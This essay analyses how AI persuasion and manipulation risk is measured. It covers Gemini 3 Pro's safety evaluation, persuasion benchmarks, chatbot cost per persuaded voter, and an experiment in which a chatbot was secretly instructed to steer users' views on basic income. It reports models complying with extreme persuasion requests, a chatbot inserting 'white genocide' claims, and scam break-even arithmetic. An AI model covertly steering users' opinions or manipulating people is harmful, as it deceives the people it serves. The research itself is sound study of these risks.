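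In the expert trial by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI initially moved opinion by 12.9 points among people who returned for the follow-up, compared with 7.3 for human persuaders. AI therefore added 5.6 points if a campaign could otherwise have hired those persuaders for the same conversations, and the full 12.9 if it couldn't have hired anyone. An evaluator who chooses a baseline without AI still has to decide which human persuaders would have been available, and can't determine that from the six cards.

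The cards can also make AI look less persuasive than it is. They argue for one side, so the studies measure how much more persuasive the AI is than a one-sided text, not its effect compared with a neutral chat. In health, where the cards were unusually convincing, this comparison could have hidden a real effect of the AI.

Google already draws on a better design for biological risks. The *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) refers to a trial in which novices attempted laboratory work with either AI models or only the internet. The researchers randomised the would-be users of the AI. An equivalent trial of manipulation would give a few hundred people a persuasive task, let half of them use AI, and measure how much each group swayed the people it tried to persuade. Adding a group with money to hire help would bring the comparison closer to the choice a real campaign or criminal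 faces.

Such a trial still wouldn't show whether the harm was severe. Google's framework doesn't give a number of deaths or a financial loss for "severe scale", whereas OpenAI's does. Suppose criminals who used AI to conduct a scam found 10 more victims per hundred conversations than they would without it, and each victim lost $5,000. The added loss would average $500 per conversation, so reaching $100 billion would take 200 million conversations. Whether anyone could hold that many depends on cost and reach, which a test of efficacy doesn't measure.

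Despite these gaps, the harm an AI adds is a better target for a safety threshold than whether it persuades better than a human, as long as evaluators estimate that harm as well as how much people change their minds.

### The result for Gemini 3 Pro

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below the full level, to get warning that a model might reach that level before the next assessment. When a model crosses the alert threshold, Google investigates how close it is to the full level and prepares a response. If the model turns out to be well below the full level, the response can include moving the alert threshold.

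In cybersecurity, for example, Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, which put it over the alert threshold. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, so Google concluded that the model had not reached the full level, but kept its safeguards in place.

Google reported that Gemini 3 Pro did not come near its alert thresholds for manipulation. The evaluation involved 610 people in the UK. Of these, 421 talked to an AI instructed to persuade them and given a list of manipulative tactics it could use, while the other 189 saw cards instead. Both Gemini 3 Pro and its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, were significantly more effective than the cards on most measures, and the two models did not differ significantly from each other.

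The report doesn't give its numerical thresholds for manipulation, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to them. The sample of 421 people could also be too small to detect a real improvement. If about half the participants talked to each model, the margin of error for the difference between the models on a yes/no measure would be about 10 percentage points. It would be wider for strengthened and flipped beliefs, since each applies to only some of the participants.

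Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, with or without instructions to persuade. Outside testers sent it about 75,000 prompts on subjects such as extremism and threats to democracy and found few overtly harmful answers. But *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade, while OpenAI's and Anthropic's recent models almost never complied on extreme topics such as radicalisation. Those tests measured whether a model would attempt to persuade, and a model that complies may still be unpersuasive.

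Google has since expanded its reporting on harmful manipulation. The chapter on it in the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) runs to about 14 pages, up from about three for Gemini 3 Pro, and includes sections on threat models and independent testing. The report's chapter on safeguards against misuse has headings for cyberattacks and for chemical and biological weapons, but none for manipulation.

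### Whether one score predicts another

King writes that success in one domain did not predict success in another. The nine studies support this in a limited sense, since Gemini 3 Pro had a large advantage over the cards in finance and almost none in health. But they tested only one model, so they can't show whether a model that outperforms other models in finance would also do so in health. A developer would need to know that before using one test to compare models.

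Dementaviciute and colleagues studied a version of that question with simulated persuadees. They took nine published automated methods, adapted them to a common set-up, and ran them on the same fifteen models. The tasks ranged from rewriting a text more persuasively to playing a con artist who asks for money. The same small OpenAI model served as the persuadee in every method that needed one.

They compared the rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two methods put the models in the same order, 0 when the orders are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation was only 0.25 across the eight methods that gave consistent results when repeated, and correcting for random noise raised it to 0.29. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine methods, and Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another.

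The tests disagreed most about the five most capable models, where disagreement matters most. The average correlation between tests was zero for those models, compared with 0.35 for ten mostly smaller ones. A developer could therefore make its best model look safer or more dangerous than a rival's just by choosing a different test.

Refusals explain part of this, because they counted as zero persuasion and different models refused different tasks. Excluding them raised the average correlation from 0.25 to 0.34. Some models also refused indirectly. When asked to write misleading evidence for a false claim, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the claim in 64% of its paragraphs, which gave it a low score. When it did argue for the false claim, it convinced the simulated reader 91% of the time, compared with a median of 63% across the models.

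A low score can therefore mean that a model can't manipulate people or that it usually won't. A model's unwillingness is reassuring only while its safeguards hold. Google warns in its framework that anyone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, may be able to remove those safeguards. Gemini's weak results on health could also reflect its safety training rather than a lack of ability. Developers can separate ability from willingness by testing a model before its final safety training, but outside researchers usually can't.

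The type of task may matter too. The five methods based on rational persuasion agreed fairly well with one another, with an average correlation of 0.56, but the three based on manipulation hardly agreed at all (0.03). With so few methods, this pattern could be due to chance, and some of the agreement arises because more capable models tend to do better at rational persuasion. Simulated persuadees may also respond differently from people, so trials with human participants might agree more closely than these methods did. Even so, the results are a good reason to distrust any single measure of how manipulative a model is.

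### Manipulation under the EU's rules

Such measurements matter for regulation because of the EU's voluntary 2025 General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Dementaviciute and colleagues report that, under the Code, companies with the most capable models agree to assess several systemic risks, including harmful manipulation. The researchers advise regulators to ask which tasks a developer used, what it told the model to do and how it scored refusals.

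According to Akbulut and colleagues, both the Code and the EU's AI Act define harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. Article 5 of the Act, for example, bans subliminal techniques and the exploitation of people's vulnerabilities only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. The Act's test is closer to Google's threshold than to a ranking against human persuaders.

Experiments can't reproduce that standard directly, because researchers can't ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers. Akbulut and colleagues used small stakes instead, and argued that minor harms to individuals can add up across a society. They also hoped that manipulative tactics would predict harmful outcomes, since a developer can count tactics in a model's messages before release without recruiting anyone. Their results give little support for this, so a developer still has to test its model on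 people to find out whether it changes their behavior.

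## Cost per persuaded voter as a baseline

An AI that persuades no better than a person could still change far more minds, because one system can hold millions of conversations at once. The professional fundraisers in the expert trial had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers, so a million conversations would take about a hundred such careers. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) puts the computing cost of a chatbot conversation at about five cents, or $50,000 for a million. Comparing one AI conversation with one human conversation leaves out this difference in scale, so an evaluator could instead compare the cost of persuading one person with AI and without it.

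### From conversations to persuaded people

The number of people a campaign persuades is a product of four terms:

people persuaded = reach × uptake × effect × persistence

cost per persuaded person = total cost / people persuaded

The effect has to be in percentage points on a yes/no measure, not points on an agreement scale. Persistence is the share of the effect that remains on the day that matters, such as polling day.

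Suppose 20% of the people a human canvasser contacts agree to talk, and the conversations have an effect of 5 percentage points. Out of 1,000 contacts, the canvasser talks to 200 people and persuades 10. Suppose an AI's conversations have an effect of 10 points, but only 1% of the people it contacts agree to talk. Out of 1,000 contacts, it talks to 10 people and persuades one. The AI is twice as persuasive per conversation, but the canvasser persuades ten times as many people per contact. If both effects last equally long, the AI costs less per persuaded voter only if each of its contacts costs less than a tenth as much as the canvasser's.

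How demanding that condition is depends on the method the AI is compared with. If a door visit costs $5, canvassing costs $500 per persuaded person, and the AI is cheaper as long as each contact costs less than 50 cents. An online advert inviting someone to chat can cost a cent or two. An uptake of 1% would be a much greater disadvantage against a campaign that also uses online adverts.

### Chatbots against campaign videos

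Chen and colleagues estimated these terms for real chatbots. One of them, Joshua Kalla, also worked on the canvassing experiments that found small effects in general elections.

For their first experiment, in December 2024, the researchers recruited 5,198 people through Prolific. The policy would let illegal immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Participants watched an unrelated video, watched a three-minute video of a teacher explaining why he supported the policy, or chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which argued for it. The researchers based the chatbot's instructions largely on training materials for human canvassers. They chose the teacher's video because it had worked well in earlier research.

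On a five-point scale that averaged three related questions, the chatbot moved people by 0.36 points and the video by 0.35. Five weeks later, among the 3,412 people who returned, the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The difference between the chatbot and the video was not statistically significant at either point. Support for the tuition policy initially rose by about 13 percentage points in both groups, and about 5 points of that increase remained at the follow-up. Presenting the chatbot as an AI or as a human made no detectable difference.

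A second experiment, with 5,267 people, compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with real campaign adverts of 30 to 60 seconds. It covered immigration, transgender people's use of public toilets, and opposition to a higher minimum wage. The adverts and the chatbot did equally well on the yes/no measure, and the adverts did slightly better on the five-point scale.

### How the researchers reached $48 to $74

To estimate what a conversation costs outside a survey, Chen and colleagues bought adverts on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk to a chatbot, some with an offer of $1 for doing so. They also calculated the price of a conversation on Prolific. They then assumed that each conversation had the lasting effect of 5 percentage points found in the first experiment, so 20 conversations would persuade one person.

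For comparison, the researchers estimated the cost of YouTube adverts that viewers can't skip. People who had to watch a video in a survey probably paid more attention than YouTube viewers do, so they asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the survey effect would remain in real life. The median answer was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. The researchers used 1%, which gives a lasting effect of 0.05 percentage points. Campaign professionals told them that 1,000 viewings had cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents each.

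| Method | Cost per conversation or viewing | Assumed lasting effect | Cost per persuaded person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Meta advert without payment | $3.68 | 5 pp | $74 |
| Chatbot, Meta advert offering $1 | $2.64 | 5 pp | $53 |
| Chatbot, Prolific | $2.39 | 5 pp | $48 |
| YouTube advert | $0.05 | 0.05 pp | $100 |

Simon, citing the journal version of the study, gives the range for chatbots as $48 to $75.

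The $100 is described as the cost of traditional campaign methods, but it covers only online video adverts, not canvassing or phone calls. Also, the "persuaded voters" are people who changed their minds about a policy, and someone can come to support lower fees for immigrants without changing their vote.

### The assumptions behind the result

The chatbot's advantage depends on assuming that adverts keep 1% of their survey effect while chatbots keep all of theirs. With the other figures unchanged, the cost per person persuaded by advert is $1 divided by the share of the effect that remains. That is $100 at 1%, $50 at 2%, and about $7 at the experts' median of 14%. Adverts become cheaper than the cheapest chatbot conversations once they keep just over 2% of their effect.

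The researchers chose such a low figure because field experiments usually find very small effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. Kalla and Broockman's best guess for general elections, 1 voter in 800, would mean a cost per persuaded voter of $40 if a single viewing had that effect and $400 if it took ten. So $100 is plausible for adverts, but the estimate of the chatbot's effect should have been reduced in a similar way. If its conversations had only 14% of the effect measured in the survey, they would cost between about $340 and $530 per persuaded person. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they may have overstated the chatbot's effect, because the Prolific participants seemed more willing to engage with it than the people recruited through Meta.

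The price of getting people's attention matters just as much. The researchers spent $96.35 on the Meta adverts that offered $1, which 8,253 people saw, or about $12 per thousand people. For the YouTube adverts, they assumed $50 per thousand viewings, though Google's own estimate was only $2.70 to $8.10. At $12 per thousand, the YouTube adverts would cost about $23 per persuaded person, less than half the price of the cheapest chatbot. An unskippable video in an election year may well cost more than an ordinary Meta advert. If so, part of the chatbot's advantage comes from where and when the researchers bought their advertising.

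A conversation in the unpaid Meta campaign cost $3.68, of which computing accounted for 5 cents. Cheaper models would therefore hardly change the cost per persuaded voter, but a cheaper way of getting people to talk would lower it a great deal.

### How many people agree to talk

According to a Chinese summary, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a news feature in *Science* in August 2026 reported that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to discuss politics with an AI. The figure comes from the paid Meta campaign by Chen and colleagues. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advert, 102 wrote at least one message to the chatbot and 73 wrote at least two. Uptake was 1.2% or 0.9%, depending on whether a conversation requires one message or two.

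Many of the other 99% probably scrolled past the advert as they would any other, rather than refusing to talk to an AI about politics. But these people were offered a dollar, and the invitation came from a university, which usually gets a better response than other organisations, so an uptake of 1% may be generous for a political campaign using the same kind of advert. The figure is weak evidence about people who are already talking to a chatbot for some other reason.

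Offering people $1 cut the advertising cost per conversation from $3.63 to 94 cents, but gift cards used up most of the saving.

The researchers concluded that chatbot persuasion would be hard to scale up. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so a chatbot that talked to all of them would persuade about 5,500. Showing the Meta advert to 130 million adults would produce about 1.1 million conversations and 57,000 persuaded people. A month of YouTube adverts could reach 42 million viewers and persuade 21,000. The effect per person reached is almost the same for both kinds of advert, at 0.044 percentage points for the chatbot and 0.05 for the video. This is because the chatbot's assumed effect is a hundred times larger, but only about one in a hundred people shown its advert would start a conversation.

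The Meta projection also assumes that the whole country would respond like the first 8,253 people. Meta may have shown the advert first to the users most likely to click on it. If so, uptake would fall as the campaign grew, and each further conversation would cost more.

### Newer models against adverts

The effect has grown since then. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested four newer models on 12,988 people in August 2025. On immigration, the chatbots raised support by an average of 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. On the minimum wage, the figures were 13.6 for the chatbots and 5.9 for the video. The second comparison is weaker because a technical fault replaced the video with a blank page, so the researchers adjusted a result from their earlier study to fit the new sample.

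Better models may not be the only reason for the improvement. The chatbots typically wrote 614 words per conversation, compared with fewer than 300 in the earlier experiments, and they no longer followed a canvassing script. In the expert trial, shortening and slowing an AI's messages was enough to remove its lead over champion debaters.

If the chatbots' lead of 20.3 to 13.5 lasted and nothing else changed, the estimate of $48 to $74 would fall to between $32 and $49. But the 2026 study has no follow-up and no cost estimate. Uptake could also grow. Raising it from 1% to 2% would persuade as many extra people as doubling the effect, and would probably be easier than raising the effect from 20 points to 40.

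### Voters in three countries

Voters' views on tuition fees may be easier to change than their votes for president. Lin and colleagues measured the effect of persuasion on votes directly in the 2025 *Nature* study, and about a third of it remained a month later.

About two months before the 2024 election, 2,306 Americans rated their preference between Harris and Trump from 0 to 100 and named the policy or personal quality that mattered most to them. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI that argued for a randomly chosen candidate. The conversation took about six minutes, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Participants knew they were talking to an AI.

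Waldron (2026) reports in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* that the pro-Harris AI moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, while the pro-Trump AI moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, using each country's leading candidates. In both countries, the AI moved voters who opposed its candidate by about 10 points. David Rand, a senior author of the study, called that "a shockingly large effect".

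Removing facts from the AI's arguments cut the effect in Canada by more than half, according to Polskie Radio. In Poland, telling the AI not to personalise its arguments made no significant difference.

Lin and colleagues suggest that the effect was smaller in the United States because Americans had already heard so much about Trump. That fits the field experiments, in which campaigns had the least influence on choices between familiar parties. At Prolific's price of $2.39 per conversation, the 2.1-point rise in intended votes for Harris would cost about $114 per vote on the day of the conversation, or roughly $340 if a third of the effect remains on election day. In Canada and Poland, about 10% of people who had not initially supported the AI's candidate switched to that candidate. At the same price, each switch would cost about $24.

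Waldron says the 3.9 points are roughly four times the effect of video adverts tested in 2016 and 2020. This compares the AI's better result among the other side's voters with an average for adverts. Compared with the same average, the pro-Trump AI was only about one and a half times as effective. The advert average also comes from earlier experiments, and Chen and colleagues object that the participants and settings were different. In a draft quoted in the article's *Peer Review File*, Lin and colleagues themselves called the effects "not that much larger" than those of adverts, particularly in the United States. They also expected that getting voters, especially the other side's supporters, to talk to a chatbot would be a major challenge.

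### What changes at scale

Multiplying the effect of one conversation by a million predicts the effect on an election only if nobody else is doing the same. If one campaign used AI to win 57,000 voters from its rival and the rival won back the same number with its own AI, the margin between them wouldn't change, and both campaigns would have paid for the conversations. The danger to an election then comes mainly from unequal access to AI or unequal budgets. The two effects may not cancel out exactly, since the pro-Harris AI moved Trump supporters further than the pro-Trump AI moved Harris supporters.

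Voters' attention is also limited. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people would talk to a political chatbot, and only once each. A single campaign would get all 10 conversations, but ten campaigns advertising to the same people would get one each. Each campaign's cost per persuaded voter would be ten times higher, even though the AI was just as persuasive. Chen and colleagues point out that competition also raises advert prices in the weeks before an election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* similarly notes that messages compete for attention, and adds that people can ignore a source.

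These limits matter less to anyone who already has an audience. ChatGPT and five of its competitors had about 121 million daily users in March 2025. Someone who controlled such a service, or broke into it, wouldn't need to pay people to start a conversation. The eight-week experiment addresses the separate question of how far covert persuasion within ordinary chatbot use can move opinion.

In fraud, unlike campaigning, a few successes can pay for many failures. Suppose a scammer takes $5,000 from each victim and pays $3.68 per conversation, as in the unpaid Meta campaign. The scammer breaks even with one victim in about 1,360 conversations. A political campaign with that success rate would pay $5,000 per vote and soon give up. A second scammer also adds more victims, rather than cancelling out the first as a rival campaign can.

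Suppose a human scammer costs $20 in wages per conversation, plus the $3.63 for adverts. The operation then needs one victim in about 210 conversations to break even. An AI only a sixth as persuasive as a human who breaks even would still make money, but it would pass any safety test of whether it was more persuasive than people.

### Measuring uptake

Because uptake is so low, a trial that compared everyone invited to talk to an AI with everyone not invited would need a huge sample. If uptake were 1% and the effect on those who talked to the AI were 5 percentage points, the trial would need about 16 million people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

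Measuring uptake separately is far more practical. The two Meta campaigns by Chen and colleagues cost $464 in total, including the gift cards. An evaluator could run similar adverts and randomly assign half the respondents to a placebo conversation, as in the canvassing studies. That would measure the effect on people who had chosen to talk, instead of relying on an estimate from paid survey participants.

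## Eight weeks of covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use

A company that runs a popular chatbot could try to influence millions of people just by instructing it to argue for a policy whenever the subject came up. This worry became concrete in May 2025, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and other unrelated subjects. Users noticed at once, but they might miss a subtler attempt.

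In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla built their own chatbot service and measured how far it could covertly change users' opinions.

### The experiment

The researchers emailed almost 5 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled. The chatbot service offered web search, voice conversations and file uploads, and participants could import their preferences from a chatbot they already used. After participants had spent four weeks getting used to the service, the researchers randomly assigned 3,160 active users to three groups.

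In the covert group, 1,422 people used a chatbot secretly instructed to argue against their views on universal basic income (regular, unconditional cash payments to everyone). Another 1,106 used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used the chatbot without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. The other two groups had a neutral chat about autumn instead.

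The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. The researchers chose basic income because few Americans have a firm view on it and it connects to everyday subjects such as jobs, money and taxes. AI companies also have some reason to promote it as a response to unemployment caused by AI.

All participants could earn $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. About 81% of each group completed the final survey, which asked three questions about basic income.

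| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Effect on a 0 to 100 scale | About 1 point | About 12 points |
| Effect on yes/no support for $1,500 a month | 1 pp (−1.6 to 3.7) | 21 pp (16.9 to 24.9) |

The covert effect is statistically significant only in a one-tailed test, and the 1-point change on the yes/no measure isn't significant at all. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment showed an effect. But the participants were not unusually hard to persuade. The open conversation moved them by 12 points, about as much as AI moved opinion in the expert trial by Hackenburg and colleagues.

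### How often the subject came up

People in the covert group had 92,308 conversations, or about 65 each. The chatbot mentioned basic income in 3.4% of these conversations, or about two per person. Four in ten people never saw a mention, and only 44% had a conversation in which the chatbot clearly argued its assigned side.

Even these figures are higher than the hidden instruction alone would have produced. After five weeks, only a third of the covert group had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics story to everyone's daily news summary and suggested economic topics on the home page. They estimate that reaching 60% without these changes would have taken 11 more weeks.

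The researchers had expected nearly everyone to see at least one mention of basic income. In tests before the launch, they replayed the opening messages of real conversations, and the chatbot raised the subject in 23% to 30% of them, about eight times the rate in actual use. Some of the replayed conversations came from paid tasks, such as researching economic data, which may explain part of the difference. An evaluator who estimated exposure from replayed conversations could also overestimate it.

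Other political subjects would have given the chatbot fewer opportunities to persuade. Economic problems came up in 1.8% of conversations and everyday questions about money and work in 4.5%, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion. At 65 conversations per user over eight weeks, only about one user in 40 would mention abortion.

The chatbot also rarely raised basic income, which limited exposure. According to an automated classifier, people had about 18 conversations each in which the topic could have come up naturally, but the chatbot raised it in only 11% of those. An instruction to raise it more often could have produced several times as many mentions, although many would probably have seemed out of place.

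### Little exposure or weak persuasion

The covert effect was about a tenth of the effect of one open conversation. To find out how much of that gap came from people the argument never reached, Velez and colleagues divided the average effect by the increase in the share of people who received the argument:

effect on people reached = 0.034 / 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never heard the chatbot argue its assigned side. If so, the argument would have had only about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation even if everyone had heard it. The fact that some people never heard it therefore explains a factor of about two in the tenfold gap.

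Timing may explain some of the rest. The survey measured the effect of the open conversation within minutes, but some of the covert arguments were weeks old by then and their effect may have faded. Among people who had a conversation with an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the survey, the estimated effect on those reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall estimate and two-fifths of the effect of the open conversation. This figure is only suggestive, because whether people were in this group depended on what they happened to talk about.

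The covert arguments were also short. The sentences that named basic income typically totaled 54 words per covert conversation, compared with 212 in the open conversation. People who saw the assigned argument at all saw it in fewer than three conversations on average, so they read roughly 150 words about the policy over eight weeks, usually while trying to do something else.

Velez and colleagues offer evidence that exposure alone does not explain the result. They used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict who would give the chatbot the most openings to persuade them. The top third had 2.4 times as many persuasive conversations as the bottom third but were no more persuaded. However, if the effect were proportional to the number of conversations, the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD further, and the experiment was too small to detect a difference that small.

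A pilot study on the same service suggests that covert persuasion can work when people discuss the subject at length. The researchers paid participants to talk to the chatbot about social media, and secretly told it either to defend social media's effect on mental health or to give a balanced account. The one-sided chatbot moved opinion by 0.17 SD more than the balanced one, five times the covert effect on basic income. About 0.10 SD remained after three weeks, and no effect was detectable after nine. The pilot wasn't preregistered, but it suggests that the effect on basic income was weak because passing remarks in conversations about other things contain little persuasion, not because the persuasion was secret.

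### Do survey experiments overstate the risk?

Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the risk AI persuasion poses to democracies, because they guarantee a persuasive conversation that rarely happens in ordinary use. A company that wanted a large effect would have to persuade openly, which regulators could control more easily and customers might resent.

Some customers noticed the persuasion even in the covert version. Customers given that version rated the chatbot about 0.13 points higher on five-point scales for bias and intent to persuade, and were slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They didn't send significantly fewer messages, but they were being paid to continue, so the experiment can't show how many would have left without payment.

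The conclusion is convincing for the threat the experiment tested, in which a company quietly tells a general assistant to mention a policy now and then. The design made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. Opinions on the policy move easily, people earned money for using the service, and the added features steered them towards economic subjects.

Other features of the experiment made persuasion harder than it might be for a determined company. The experiment used a restrained instruction and two existing models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5, without training either to persuade. Participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material. They had used the chatbot for only four weeks beforehand, while many people have used theirs for years. The experiment also didn't test slanting the sources that a chatbot cites, which a company could do instead of adding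 arguments.

The comparison also favours the open conversation, because nobody measured whether its effect lasted. The researchers had planned a second survey four weeks later but cancelled it when they saw how small the covert effect was. If the open conversation's effect faded as the effects of GPT-4o conversations did in the British study, about 0.14 SD would remain after a month. That would be about four times the covert effect instead of ten times.

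A small effect can matter if it reaches enough people. One percentage point would be 100,000 of every 10 million users, though the confidence interval runs from no effect to 370,000. The covert effect is also about as large as that of watching a presidential campaign advert in the experiments by Coppock and colleagues, who measured opinions straight after people watched the advert. The covert figure is an average over everyone in the group, including people who never saw the argument. A company that controlled a chatbot could therefore match a decent advertising campaign without buying adverts.

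### Political conversations before an election

Opportunities to persuade also depend on the time of year. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* reports that politics made up about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in April and May 2026, ranking 66th of 189 topics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) uses broader categories and covers a week in late September. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75% of conversations that week, elections and voting 0.51%, and requests for advice on how to vote about 0.01%, or about 25 in a sample of 250,000.

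On Election Day, more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai were about elections or voting, according to Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026). This was about ten times the September share, and higher than the rate at which the covert chatbot mentioned basic income.

Most of these people wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood. But requests for help with comparing the options or making a choice were much more common when people asked about ballot measures and elections for judges. Voters often know little about these contests, and field experiments have found that campaigns can change votes on ballot measures. A company that slanted its chatbot's answers only on such questions, in the last few days before an election, might have a much larger effect than the eight-week experiment found. The chatbot wouldn't need to raise the subject,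 so users would have less reason to be suspicious.

### How campaigns used AI in 2026

American campaigns also used chatbots openly in the midterms, mainly to text voters. CBS News describes the campaign of Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia who calls himself "personally pretty against AI". His chatbots, like those of other campaigns, worked from material the campaign had approved. Such chatbots can hold thousands of conversations a day, in which they record what voters care about and sometimes try to change their minds.

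NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a human normally writes and sends the first text and the AI takes over if the voter answers. One supplier, Convos, had worked with 10 campaigns in 2025 and with about 50 by July 2026. Another, Vector Political, said it had sent 2.5 million texts that year and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one per hundred texts. That rate is close to the uptake Chen and colleagues found with their Meta adverts. The company also said 5% to 10% of people replied, so most replies can't have led to what it counts as a conversation.

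Those numbers are far too small to change a national result. If each conversation had the lasting 5-percentage-point effect that Chen and colleagues assumed, Vector's conversations would have persuaded 1,000 to 1,500 people across all its campaigns. The suppliers' figures also describe how many people replied, not how many changed their minds.

### The dispute over real-world evidence

Tadepalli thinks that if AI were superhuman at persuasion in practice, its effects would have been visible in these elections. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated adverts, about 90% of it on the Republican side. Yet Republicans did badly, and polls had underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. He adds that only 1.7% of voters replied to one campaign's chatbot. He also cites OpenAI's first report on foreign influence operations, in which none of five operations that used the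 company's models scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread.

The advertising figures are weak evidence about AI persuasion because an advert made with AI has none of the back-and-forth that makes chatbots persuasive in experiments. A four-point polling error could also hide a one-point benefit to Republicans. The influence operations are more relevant, since their operators had every reason to use AI as persuasively as possible, but the report on them dates from 2024, before most of the models in the expert trial existed. Tadepalli's best evidence is the low reply rate, which supports his explanation that experiments give the AI an attentive audience, which it would otherwise have to attract.

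Simon makes a similar argument and adds that changing a view someone already holds is even harder than getting their attention. He expects these obstacles to limit helpful persuasion too, such as getting people to quit smoking. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, raise another problem with enforced exposure, which is that most studies ignore whether people consider AI outreach legitimate. Unlike a paid participant, who has a reason to keep reading, a voter who objects to hearing from a machine can block the number.

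In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch goes further and uses the lack of visible effects to judge how persuasive the systems are. He places them between the median person and the median professional, partly because people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use AI about as much as other office workers do, and much less than software engineers. He expects they would use it more if it worked at a professional level. He still thinks superhuman persuasion could arrive soon, and regards it as one of the most important risks from AI.

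Campaigns might be slow to adopt AI even if it is very persuasive. Suppliers told NPR that campaigns are reluctant to admit using AI, and a company that works for progressive groups said that the risk of a chatbot giving false information outweighed the benefits. California and North Dakota require campaigns to tell voters when they are texting with a machine. It is also much harder for campaigns than for software engineers to tell whether AI works. An engineer can run a program and find out in seconds, while a campaign would need a large randomised trial to learn whether its chatbot had won any votes.

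Experiments may also understate how persuasive models can be. Linch points out that researchers face practical and ethical limits and that published studies lag behind the newest models. This would widen, rather than explain, the gap between models' persuasive ability and how little persuasion is visible outside experiments.

The eight-week experiment offers a better explanation because it measured AI's effect in two settings, using people from the same sample. AI changed their views a great deal in a conversation about the policy but very little in ordinary use. A lack of visible effects is therefore poor evidence that AI lacks persuasive skill, which weakens Linch's estimate of ability. Tadepalli and Simon have a stronger case, because the lack of effects is good evidence that skill alone has so far had little influence on elections.

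### A friend or adviser as the human baseline

The experiment can't show whether the covert chatbot was more or less persuasive than a person, because it had no human persuaders. A friend, a colleague or a financial adviser with a political opinion would be a closer comparison than a champion debater, because the chatbot spent eight weeks helping people with other things and occasionally mentioned a policy.

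Such people could be more persuasive than the chatbot even if they argued less well. A friend can bring up politics unprompted, whereas a chatbot that did so might seem to be malfunctioning. A friend can also return to the subject a week later and rely on years of trust. But friends may be less persuasive because they often know each other's opinions and have already argued about them. An adviser is the closest match to an assistant, since people go to both for help and expect neither to have a hidden purpose.

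The experiments by Hackenburg, Salvi, Liu and their colleagues don't provide this baseline. Their human persuaders were strangers who met each persuadee in a single session, and deep canvassers were strangers too. Linch's estimate of real-world ability includes sustained relationships, but it is his overall judgment, not a measurement.

A trial could recruit pairs of friends or colleagues and ask one person in each pair to argue for a particular policy whenever it came up naturally over eight weeks. Pairs in a control group would get no such request. Both people in each pair would need to know at the start that the study might involve persuasion, as participants in the chatbot experiment did. The researchers would have to record how often the policy came up, because friends might persuade more people simply by mentioning it more often.

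The size needed for such a trial depends on how persuasive friends are. If their effect were 0.1 SD and the measurements were as precise as in the chatbot experiment, about 650 pairs would give an 80% chance of detecting it. Showing that friends were no more persuasive than the covert chatbot would take several thousand pairs.
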